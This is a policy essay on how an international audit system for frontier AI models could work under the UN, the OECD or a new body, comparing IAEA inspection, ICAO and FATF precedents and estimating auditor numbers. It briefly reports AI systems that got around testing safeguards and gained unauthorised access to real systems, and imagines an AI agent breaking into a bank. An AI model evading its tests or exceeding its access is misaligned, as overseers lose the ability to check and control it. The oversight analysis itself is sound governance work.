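# A Global Audit System for AI Models under the UN or the OECD: Design Options and Institutional Choices

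## What an international audit of AI models means, and who has asked for one

In an international audit of an AI model, independent auditors would examine the model, its safeguards or its developer's practices under rules shared by several states. They would compare their findings with criteria fixed in advance and report a conclusion. No international body does this today. Some governments run institutes that test AI models, the United Nations has a scientific panel and a forum for dialogue on AI, and developers let some outsiders test their models. But states have given no organisation a mandate to audit models wherever they come from.

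Two requests in the autumn of 2026 made international audits of AI models a diplomatic issue. In September the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. In November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to produce a framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, within a year. Both requests concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A model's developer is the organisation that trains it and decides on its release.

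### Audit, evaluation, certification and accreditation

Diplomats and journalists use "testing", "audit" and "certification" loosely, but the differences between them matter a great deal. Aviation is a convenient example of these differences.

An evaluation is a test of what something can do or tends to do. For example, test pilots slow a prototype airliner until its wings lose lift, and record the speed at which this happens. Similarly, a researcher can give an AI model a hundred hacking tasks and count how many it completes. The result is a measurement, and judging whether it is acceptable is a separate step.

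An audit covers more than an evaluation, which supplies part of the evidence. An aircraft examiner, for example, reads the flight-test records, checks that the instruments worked, visits the factory, compares all of this with written criteria and reports a conclusion. An auditor of an AI developer might accept every number in a hacking test and still report a failure, because the developer had tested an older version of the model than the one it released.

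Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Flight tests, factory inspections and document reviews all count, and a manufacturer's own signed declaration can too. Certification is the narrower case in which an outside party states in writing that the requirements are met, as when an aviation authority certifies an airliner's design. An audit can lead to a certificate or just to a report, which a regulator or buyer may or may not act on.

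Accreditation is an authority's confirmation that an outside examiner is competent and impartial enough to do a specific kind of work. A laboratory accredited to test how fast aircraft seat fabric catches fire would need separate accreditation to test metal fatigue. Similarly, a firm that is very good at testing whether a model can break into computers may not know how to test whether the model can help someone grow a pathogen.

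The airliner comparison also illustrates the difference between a model and a product. Aviation authorities certify engines separately from the aircraft that carry them. One type of engine may be used on several types of aircraft, and its certificate does not establish that any of them is airworthy. An AI model is like the engine. It is a trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers (the weights) that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. A product adds instructions, filters, databases, connections to other software and a user interface. The same model can be used in a chatbot, a programming tool and a hospital's records system. Some dangers, such as an ability to find and exploit security holes, carry over from the model to every product, and an auditor would learn little about them from a clean audit of the hospital system. Others appear only in one product, for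 instance when the hospital's system supplies a patient's weight in pounds and the model treats it as kilograms. A clean audit of the model would not catch that kind of fault.

Audits also differ in who carries them out. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself, as when a manufacturer's quality department inspects the production line or a developer's own staff attack their model to find its weaknesses. In a second-party audit, the customer examines the supplier, as when an airline sends inspectors to the factory before it pays. In a third-party audit, the examiner is neither the seller nor the buyer.

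In AI, the label "third-party" can overstate an auditor's independence. An evaluator is formally a third party even if the developer pays it and can decline to invite it back. So is a national AI institute (a government body that tests advanced models) whose government wants the developer to prosper. If that government also buys the model, the institute is close to a second party. Politicians who ask for "independent" audits usually mean third-party ones, but the word does not specify whom the auditor must be independent from.

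### Why national audits leave most countries out

A few countries host nearly all the developers of frontier models, but the models are used almost everywhere. Most governments therefore depend on tests they cannot run and whose results they cannot check. National audits might be enough if every country that used frontier models also made them.

Before the November summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that many countries lack the computing power and talent to develop AI, as well as the capacity to test models from elsewhere or prepare for incidents such as cybersecurity breaches. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Gill cited a World Bank count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. These teams respond to cyber incidents and do not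 audit models, so the figure is only a rough proxy for audit capacity. Still, a country with no team to respond to a breach is unlikely to have one that can test whether a model could cause a breach.

Language differences make this dependence worse. Models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries the UN's own news report. The UN's scientific panel on AI has therefore stressed the value of countries testing systems in their own languages. A developer's home government has little reason to do that testing for them, so even a thorough and honest audit there can miss faults that matter in other countries.

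At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in Britain, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies discussed how to test the next generation of AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) reports that governments recognised a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after deployment. Governments also planned to share the outcomes with other countries where a model would be deployed, when they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". The plan did not involve an international auditor. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, as its contribution.

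The plan identifies the right recipients, but the host government decides what is safe and appropriate to share, and the receiving country has no right to request a result or repeat the test. None of the ten countries in that session was in Africa or Latin America, though the participants said they would look to support testing in developing countries.

Guterres argued for common rules in July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. In remarks published by the UN, he said that when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology", and that when they do not, the result is a patchwork. This supports shared tests but does not yet show the need for an international organisation, since states could in principle agree on tests and still run them at home.

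### The September call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the most specific of the recent requests on 21 September 2026, during the run-up to a UN Security Council meeting on AI. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is about a page long. Its signatories pointed to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and they made three demands:

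- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation".
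- UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a defined level of ability or risk at which extra duties begin.

The word "audit" does not appear in the text, and the demands differ considerably in strength. The first is for "mandatory" testing, but the signatories addressed it to companies and named no authority to require it. Only the third concerns an international body, and its verb is "explore". "Enable verification" could equally mean sending inspectors into a developer's offices or publishing a method for national institutes to apply. A government could sign the call in good faith with either meaning in mind, which probably helped to gather signatures.

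The 22 signatories at the launch were the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, and 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). Eleven of the countries were European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

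The missing signatories matter more for an audit system, because an auditor needs the cooperation of the states where developers work. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries on 25 September, still not including the United States or China. By 20 November, Gill put the total at 32 states and the European Commission, but did not name the states.

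Three of the states absent in September, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a related text on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as its first signatories nine states and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google, Meta and xAI, which had all been at Bletchley Park, are not listed.

The Paris signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also endorsed independent third-party evaluation, but placed it under "competent national authorities", and the developers promised to support outside evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories proposed no new institution, so the version of auditing that developers have signed leaves oversight with national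 governments.

### The Bridgetown request

Guterres made the second request on 23 November 2026 in Bridgetown, Barbados, at an AI safety summit hosted by the UN and the Barbadian government. According to the Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he asked member states to draw up a common framework for managing AI risk within twelve months. It should be "globally inclusive and principles-based" and backed by "independent and credible oversight". In the UN's softer account from the same day, carried by allAfrica, states would "begin discussions" on such a framework. Under the framework described there, states would agree on the same safety measures, test models in similar ways, and set standards and minimum rules on transparency, and countries that could not manage this alone would get help.

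The contents also include "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models", the closest the UN has come to asking for an international audit. Guterres did not specify who would evaluate the models or who would oversee whom. Three days earlier, Gill had described the proposal more narrowly, saying "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", but a framework that countries can use to build their own national safety infrastructure. If that description holds, the oversight would have no legal force of its own, and auditors would have access to a developer only with its consent or under some state's domestic law.

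Guterres also said at the summit that no single model of managing AI risk suits every country, and he asked for comparable assessments, common terminology and lessons from serious accidents, according to Xinhua's report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). Countries would need these to understand one another's results, but a central inspectorate would need much more.

The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome. The event produced a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes as an appeal for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of processors to give countries basic computing power. This matters for audits because a country that cannot run a large model cannot repeat anyone's tests on it. Guterres leaves office at the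 end of December 2026, so nearly all of the one-year deadline falls to a successor whom states had not yet chosen when he spoke.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, took a position closer to a customer's. Mottley agreed that a developer should pay if its AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and that the government should have a "kill switch" to stop the use of that developer's models in an emergency. Mottley argued that the ability to say "No more" has to be a condition of the sale. This second-party approach needs no new organisation, but a small market may not be able to get such terms from a very large seller.

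### One model, three countries

Suppose a developer in the United States trains a frontier model and serves it to customers from data centres in Ireland. A hospital network in Kenya uses the model through a product that reads patients' notes, some in Swahili, and ranks them by who should see a specialist first. Ireland and Kenya signed the September call at its launch, but the United States did not.

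Each of the three governments has power over a different part of the system. American authorities have the most direct power over the developer, and so over its training records, internal test results and unreleased versions of the model. Irish authorities have jurisdiction over the data centres, which hold a running copy of the weights, and can draw on European law. Kenyan authorities can regulate the hospitals and test the product from the outside, by feeding it the notes of imaginary patients and having doctors check the ranking. But they cannot inspect the weights or the training records, and their test results may no longer hold once the developer switches to a new version of the model.

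If the product ranks patients badly because of how it handles Swahili notes, Kenyan testers are most likely to find out. To learn whether the model could help an intruder break into the hospitals' computers, testers need to see what it can do with its safeguards off, which in practice means working with the developer. The safeguards might also work in English but fail in Swahili. Finding that fault requires both the access that the Americans can compel and the language skills that the Kenyans have, and no existing arrangement obliges anyone to bring them together.

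A design for an international audit system has to settle five things about this case:

1. Who examines the model? It could be international inspectors, American regulators whose work an international body checks, or a national institute whose results Kenya agrees to accept.
2. Who hosts the system? The candidates are the UN, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that sets many economic standards) and a new organisation.
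3. Who is qualified to audit, who decides that, and who pays them?
4. What do the auditors test, how far can anyone rely on the tests, and how much of the model does the developer have to show them?
5. What follows from a bad finding? The hospitals in Kenya might get a warning, the data centres in Ireland might have to stop serving the model, or the developer might simply receive a confidential letter.

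## International inspectors who audit models themselves

In the most centralised design, one international body has its own staff examine models, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog in Vienna, examine nuclear plants. An audit would have four steps:

1. A developer trains a model above an agreed threshold and tells its government, which declares the model to the international body. The declaration covers where the developer keeps the weights, how much computing power the training took and what the developer's own tests found.
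2. Auditors from the body visit the developer. They repeat some of its tests, run their own, and check that the declared model is the one customers get.
3. The auditors send a report to a governing board of member states.
4. The board accepts the report, sets a deadline for corrections, or finds that the state has broken its obligations and refers the case to a higher political body.

For example, if the United States joined the system, inspectors could test the American model that Kenyan hospitals use from data centres in Ireland. They could do this at the developer's offices with the model's safeguards off. The inspectors could include Swahili speakers, so one team would have both the access and the language skills. They could also visit Ireland to confirm that the copy there matches the one they tested. Kenyan regulators would still have to deal with faults in the software that ranks patients,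 because that product is not itself a frontier model.

If the United States stayed out, the inspectors could test the running copy in Ireland as far as Irish law allowed. They would not see the training records or any unreleased version. This is the more realistic scenario for now, since the United States did not even sign the September call.

### Treaty proposals

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties along these lines. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023. Most would regulate a model once its training has used more than a set amount of compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations performed. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and outsiders have some chance of counting the chips used for training because they are physical objects from a few suppliers.

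The drafters disagree widely about where to set the threshold. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose 10^21 operations, and the campaign group PauseAI proposes 10^25, ten thousand times as many. The EU's AI Act also uses 10^25 to identify models with "systemic risk".

Some of the drafts go well beyond inspection. Under Tolga Bilge's draft, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10^23 operations, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10^25. Commercial developers had passed the upper limit before the review came out, so such a treaty would have to deal with models already in wide use.

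Scholefield and colleagues recommend a less centralised system. Their proposed treaty would require audits of models, information security and governance above a compute threshold. An international network of national AI institutes would oversee the audits and have the authority to pause development.

### How nuclear inspection works

Nuclear safeguards are the IAEA's checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. They start with bookkeeping. According to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, a national authority measures the material that the country's plants receive, produce, ship and lose, the state reports the totals to the IAEA, and inspectors check the report.

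Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 200 and ships 150. It should hold 550. If inspectors find 540, the plant's operator has to explain the missing ten. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved or opened a container. In 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

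This can catch a state that takes material out of a declared plant, but it does little against a state that builds a secret one. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The Additional Protocol was created in response in 1997. Under this second agreement, a state reports on its wider nuclear industry and lets inspectors into undeclared locations at short notice. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had a protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

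The extra access changes what the agency can conclude. In its statement for 2024, which Energy Jobline (2025) reposted, the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states with both agreements was in peaceful use. It was still evaluating whether another 61 states had undeclared material. For 31 states with a full safeguards agreement but no protocol, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. Likewise, an AI inspectorate with access only to declared models could not say whether a developer had trained another model elsewhere.

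For each state, the agency's analysts estimate how long every possible route to weapons material would take. Routes that would take two years or less, and those that use the most sensitive material, get the most frequent and intensive checks. An AI body could rank developers in a similar way, though a frontier developer can release several generations of models in two years.

If inspectors find a violation, the case goes to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors. The Board can declare the state in non-compliance, as it did with Iran in June 2025, and can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the mandate of a panel of experts on Iran, according to a UK government statement carried by Newsroom America. As permanent members, the United States and China could each block Council action over their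 own developers' models.

A fairly small organisation does all this. The IAEA has some 2,560 employees, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat* (2021), but most do other work, such as promoting nuclear medicine. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts the number of inspectors at 350. The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million goes to verification, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025).

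### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The most serious difference is who gets inspected. Nuclear inspectors mainly check that states without nuclear weapons are not making them. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, accept IAEA inspections only at selected facilities, under voluntary offers. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the countries that are furthest ahead, which would be like giving the IAEA the right to enter American weapons laboratories.

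Chemical inspection is a better precedent on this point. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons for every member, and the United States and China both let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspect their private chemical industries under it. States must declare, for example, plants that made more than 200 tonnes of certain organic chemicals in the previous year. The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections for 2026, compared with 241 per year before the pandemic, according to India's statement *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), which urges a return to 241 in 2027. So large powers will let foreign inspectors into commercial plants, at least for weapons they have all agreed to give up, but nobody is proposing that they give up AI.

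Auditors also could not detect the theft of model weights by counting files. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the stock, but a thief can copy a file of weights and leave the original in place. Auditors would therefore have to examine the developer's security, and even then could conclude only that a theft was unlikely.

Nuclear inspectors also know what quantity of missing material is significant. The IAEA uses a figure of eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. AI capability has no agreed unit. Compute can be counted, but it measures a model's inputs, and better algorithms get more capability from the same compute each year. Miotti and Wasil would have states meet at least annually to revise their threshold. Other researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues would revise thresholds "every couple of months", which is very fast for a treaty body.

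The comparison works best for the physical side of AI. Large training runs need buildings full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. States could declare these sites, and inspectors could check the declarations without knowing what makes a model dangerous. But inspectors would learn only where someone could train a frontier model, and very little about whether the model was safe.

### Which steps a public body should do itself

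An international body could also contract out parts of an audit. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) examines how nine existing audit regimes divide the work between officials and private auditors. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. Three of the nine concern cybersecurity, which makes the sample less varied.

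The researchers split each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and recorded who did each part. They then rated each industry high, medium or low on seven conditions, using public proxies. They estimated uncertainty about the risks from the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft, scarcity of skills from salaries, and public concern from the number of Google News results. They scored the ratings from one to three, averaged them for each industry and compared the average with the share of auditing done by officials.

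Officials did more of the auditing where the harm to outsiders could be severe or was hard to predict, where checking a company's claims required intrusive tests, where the evidence was sensitive and where a few firms dominated the market. They were most involved in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence and officials only supervise them.

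Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public supervision could handle most governance and security audits, along with standard benchmark tests. An international inspectorate that divided the work this way would need fewer permanent staff, who would focus on the work that states would least like to leave to a contractor.

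This is reasonable advice, but the evidence for it is fairly limited. The study did not measure whether any of the nine regimes catches faults, so it shows what governments tend to do but not whether they are right to do it. Each regime also operates within one jurisdiction, so the US aviation authority, for example, does not need another country's permission to enter an American factory.

The study's staffing estimates are even rougher. The researchers counted about 1,800 US officials who audit a civil aircraft industry with revenue of $63 billion, or 29 per billion dollars. At that rate, the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024, would need about 720. The ratio for medical devices gives 100 to 200, and the ratio for radio devices gives fewer than 30. They settled on "100s" for a jurisdiction like the United States. But they acknowledge that revenue is a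 poor guide to the number of audits. If a developer doubles its sales of the same model, there is still only one model to audit.

### How many auditors it would take

Staffing needs are better estimated from the audits themselves. Suppose the body carries out 30 audits a year and each takes 12 people eight weeks, for a total of 2,880 person-weeks. If each auditor works 44 weeks a year, the body needs about 65 full-time auditors.

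However, developers keep changing their models after release. If each of the 30 gets two substantial updates a year, and auditing an update takes half as much work as the first audit, the load doubles. Continuous monitoring would add three people per model for all 52 weeks of the year. The last row of the table shows the second year, when 30 new models have arrived and the first 30 are still in use but no longer updated.

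| Illustrative workload | Person-weeks a year | Full-time auditors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 audits | 2,880 | 65 |
| With two updates to each model | 5,760 | 131 |
| With monitoring of 30 models as well | 10,440 | 237 |
| With monitoring of 60 models | 15,120 | 344 |

The monitoring workload depends on how many models are still in use, so it can keep rising even if the number of new models needing a first audit each year levels off. By the second year, this hypothetical body would have about as many auditors as the IAEA has inspectors for the whole world.

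Twelve people for eight weeks may also be too few. Stein and colleagues asked 11 people from AI developers, regulators, universities and nonprofits how much work each part of an audit would take within one to three years if the risks proved high. For several kinds of test, including attacks on the model by weapons experts, the answer was 10 to 100 people for a month. The low ends of their ranges for testing one model add up to about 190 person-weeks, twice the 96 in the example, and 30 such audits would take nearly 130 auditors. At the high ends, the same 30 audits would take more than 1,100 auditors, a range so wide that it mostly shows nobody yet knows what a thorough audit involves.

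Money looks like a smaller obstacle, at least at the low end. The IAEA's verification budget comes to about €490,000 per inspector, including laboratories and equipment. At that rate, 65 auditors would cost about €32 million a year. AI auditors would probably cost more because of their salaries and the computing power their tests use.

### Consent, pay and recruitment

The main objection is that inspectors can work only where a state lets them in. Iran has a safeguards agreement in force but has kept inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. In February 2026 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable" (IAEA, 2026). In November it refused to discuss the return of inspections while under threat of attack, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein,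 2026). The agency cannot verify what has happened to Iran's stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium.

One reply is that a refusal is informative. The agency told its members that the lack of information was "a matter of proliferation concern". Without an inspection system, Iran would have breached no obligation, and there would have been no official report of a breach. This argument has some force, but it is much stronger when other states already distrust the one that refuses. If the United States turned away AI inspectors on grounds of national security, many of its allies would probably accept the explanation.

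Another reply is that states can consent in part. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they accept inspections of particular facilities and materials. The United States could likewise offer individual models for audit without joining a treaty. This would help the Kenyan hospitals if the model they use were among those offered. But the offering state would choose what the inspectors see, and it has little reason to choose the model it is most worried about.

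Matching industry pay is another problem. Stein and colleagues found average American salaries of up to $182,000 for deep-learning engineers, compared with up to $128,000 for aircraft engineers, and the leading AI developers pay far above the average. Stein and colleagues suggest funding public auditors from both public money and industry fees. They also argue that high public concern about a risk makes it easier for a public body to build expertise.

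The IAEA's recent history counts against that second argument. Few risks worry the public more than nuclear weapons, and the agency says demand for its services is rising. Its member states still froze its budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027, which cut €51 million from the original proposal. The EU complained that €124.2 million in dues for 2025, nearly a third of the total, remained unpaid. An AI inspectorate with a budget like that could not double its staff in two years if it needed to.

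Recruitment would be slow even with the money. The IAEA's staff come from more than 125 countries, and its members want more applicants from under-represented states and want geography considered even when hiring consultants, according to an IAEA staffing report. A body that audits models for the whole world has good reasons to recruit widely, including the need for Swahili speakers on the team. But people who can test a frontier model are scarce and work mostly in a few countries, so a rule that spreads posts across many countries will leave some of them empty for longer.

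Stein and colleagues propose a standing pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance so that the public body can call them in quickly. This would help when several models are released in quick succession, but it would help less with monitoring, which needs the same people every week. Many of the best candidates also already work for the developers or hope to.

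## Auditing national regulators instead of models

An international body that audited governments instead of models would need fewer inspectors and no access to model weights. Under this design, known as jurisdictional certification, each state regulates its own developers and the international body checks whether the state does so properly. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the fullest version. The paper, two of whose twelve authors worked at Microsoft, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave them to regulate companies and models.

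### How certification would work

States with leading developers would first set up their own AI regulators and help other countries build similar ones. Like-minded states would then found the organisation, which would write minimum standards with national regulators. It would examine whether each state has put the standards into law and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them.

The standards could require three kinds of national licence:

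- **Models.** A developer would need a licence to train or release a model above some amount of compute, for example 10^24 operations. It would tell the regulator in advance about the data, training procedure and hardware, and either the developer or a third party would evaluate the risks.
- **Developers.** Companies that train large models would have to show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules in the past.
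- **Data centres.** Operators with more than, say, 1,000 specialised chips would account for every chip they buy, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

Certification would matter because members would bar imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those states. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes a basic form of this scheme, in which each member chooses whether to restrict trade, from a strong form, in which a state has to write the restrictions into its own law before the organisation will certify it.

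Normally, states that want to punish a rule-breaker must agree to act, and each would rather let the others bear the burden. Under the strong form, the ban is already in every member's law, so it applies by default and the states that want to avoid it must organise instead. But if one key market left, others might follow, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the strong form could then shrink to the basic one or collapse.

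A few states could start the regime without a treaty, since each would act through its own law. Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that "even a very partial international consensus" would be enough, because the trade restrictions would give other states a reason to join. Their 2023 proposal allows six months after a summit to agree on the organisation's structure. That is ambitious, but in 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Talks take much longer, as Trager, Kreps and Harack note, when groups of countries want different things.

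### Why examine regulators and not developers

The main reason to audit national regulators instead of models is secrecy. To judge a frontier model, an auditor may have to learn a lot about how the developer built it, and an international inspector could pass that on to a rival country. Under certification, only the developer's own government learns it. Trager and colleagues also expect national regulators to act faster than a body that has to refer violations to the UN Security Council.

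This only partly protects the developer's secrets, because the people who write the standards need to know the state of the art. Suppose a developer finds a way to train models with a tenth of the compute. A model that used to take 10^24 operations now takes 10^23 and no longer needs a licence. To correct the threshold, the organisation has to learn that the method exists, which the developer and its government would prefer to hide. A state could recommend a new threshold without explaining it, or brief the director and a few staff in private, as intelligence services do with the IAEA. The authors think such measures would help but probably not solve the problem.

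Certification also needs fewer international staff. ICAO, which audits national aviation regulators, has 193 member states and a roster of more than 110 auditors, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). The hypothetical model inspectorate needed 344 by its second year. But certification moves the work of testing models to national regulators, who would be hiring from the same small pool of experts.

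Many countries could not build such a regulator. The organisation would offer to monitor companies on their behalf, but each state would keep the power to punish those companies. This could also make a small state's oversight more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once made a similar point when he said that people might not trust a sign saying that a building's owner had inspected the lift.

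### The Kenyan hospitals under certification

In a system that included the United States and Kenya, the American regulator would oversee tests of a model that Kenyan hospitals use, and international auditors would visit the regulator. They might read the licensing law, count the qualified testers, pull ten licence files at random and ask what the regulator did each time a test went badly. If the United States passed the audit, Kenya would admit the model, although neither Kenya nor the international organisation had examined it.

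The American regulator would probably find the fault with Swahili notes only if the standards required tests in the languages of the countries where a model is sold. Kenya would therefore gain more from helping to write the standards than from the audits. Kenya could ask the organisation to monitor a Kenyan company that makes the patient-ranking product, but not the American developer, because only the state with jurisdiction over a company can make that request.

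If the United States stayed out, Kenya and Ireland would have to bar the model, though in practice the EU would decide for Ireland because it sets its members' trade policy. The hospitals would lose a tool they rely on, and the developer would lose a small market. Kenya would therefore have good reason to wait until some large markets had joined.

### ICAO's audits of aviation regulators

ICAO, a UN agency, has audited states' oversight of aviation safety since 1999, but it does not certify aircraft or airlines. Its auditors ask national authorities a standard set of questions, 790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024, and request evidence. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers to the auditors' satisfaction.

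The questions cover eight "critical elements" of a working regulator. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives the average scores for 159 states:

| Critical element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. Authorities with staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | 48.5 | 63.2 |
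| 5. Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The overall average rose from 62.5% to 68.7% over the decade and reached 69% in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. But the first five elements, which cover law, institutions, training and guidance, rose by an average of 9.6 points, while the last three, which cover how the regulator applies these, rose by an average of only 3.7 points.

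Repeat audits are better evidence of whether states change their conduct. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. The average change was positive, which ICAO interprets as a tendency to improve, but 44% of repeat audits ended in a lower score, so the system does not improve states reliably. ICAO chooses whom to audit partly by risk, so these figures may look worse than the typical state's record.

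Nigeria is an example of the process working well. It scored 70.12% in 2023 and planned corrections for the faults that auditors had found. An ICAO team returned in April 2026 to collect evidence on those plans, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), and the score rose to 91.45%, as Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports.

It is harder to show that the audits prevent crashes. Fatal accidents have fallen well below the number ICAO projects from the best accident rate of 1975 to 1999, but ICAO credits better technology and other safety measures as well as the audits. Trager and colleagues point out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. But the audits began only in 1999, so most of that period is not evidence of their effect.

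ICAO leaves penalties to its members. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether a country's regulator meets ICAO standards and can ban that country's airlines from the United States if the regulator does not. China and the EU have related rules. The proposed AI import ban follows this arrangement, in which an international body sets the standard and large markets enforce it.

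### Shipping and money laundering

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, audits how its roughly 175 member states apply its rules. These audits have been mandatory since 2016. The IMO cannot enforce its recommendations, but ports can detain or turn away ships from a state that stops complying with key standards. The IMO calls the possible economic consequences "serious and far reaching". Trager and colleagues give no figures on whether states improve after an audit, so their shipping example supports the case for penalties more than the case for audits. Software also doesn't have to pass through a port where an inspector can stop it, as a ship does.

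The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its "mutual evaluations" grade each country twice. The grade for technical compliance covers whether the country's laws and institutions meet 40 recommendations, and the grade for effectiveness covers whether its system achieves 11 outcomes. A country with an excellent law but no convictions could do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness.

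The FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and monitor them as they work to fix the problems by agreed dates. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June 2026, including Kenya. In October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Iran, North Korea and Myanmar remained on a separate high-risk list, and the FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

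The grey list works mainly through banks. After the October changes, a unit of the US Treasury told American financial institutions to consider the FATF's position when they review their risk policies. A listed country can therefore find it harder to do business abroad even if no government imposes a ban.

States do respond, and at least ten left the grey list between October 2025 and October 2026. Four of them, Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa, had completed their action plans, according to FATF (2025). Trager and colleagues also report that 76% of countries complied with the 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This is strong evidence that states changed their laws, but they acknowledge that it is much harder to find out whether criminals launder less money. The FATF's new round of evaluations puts more emphasis on results.

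### Passing on paper and failing in practice

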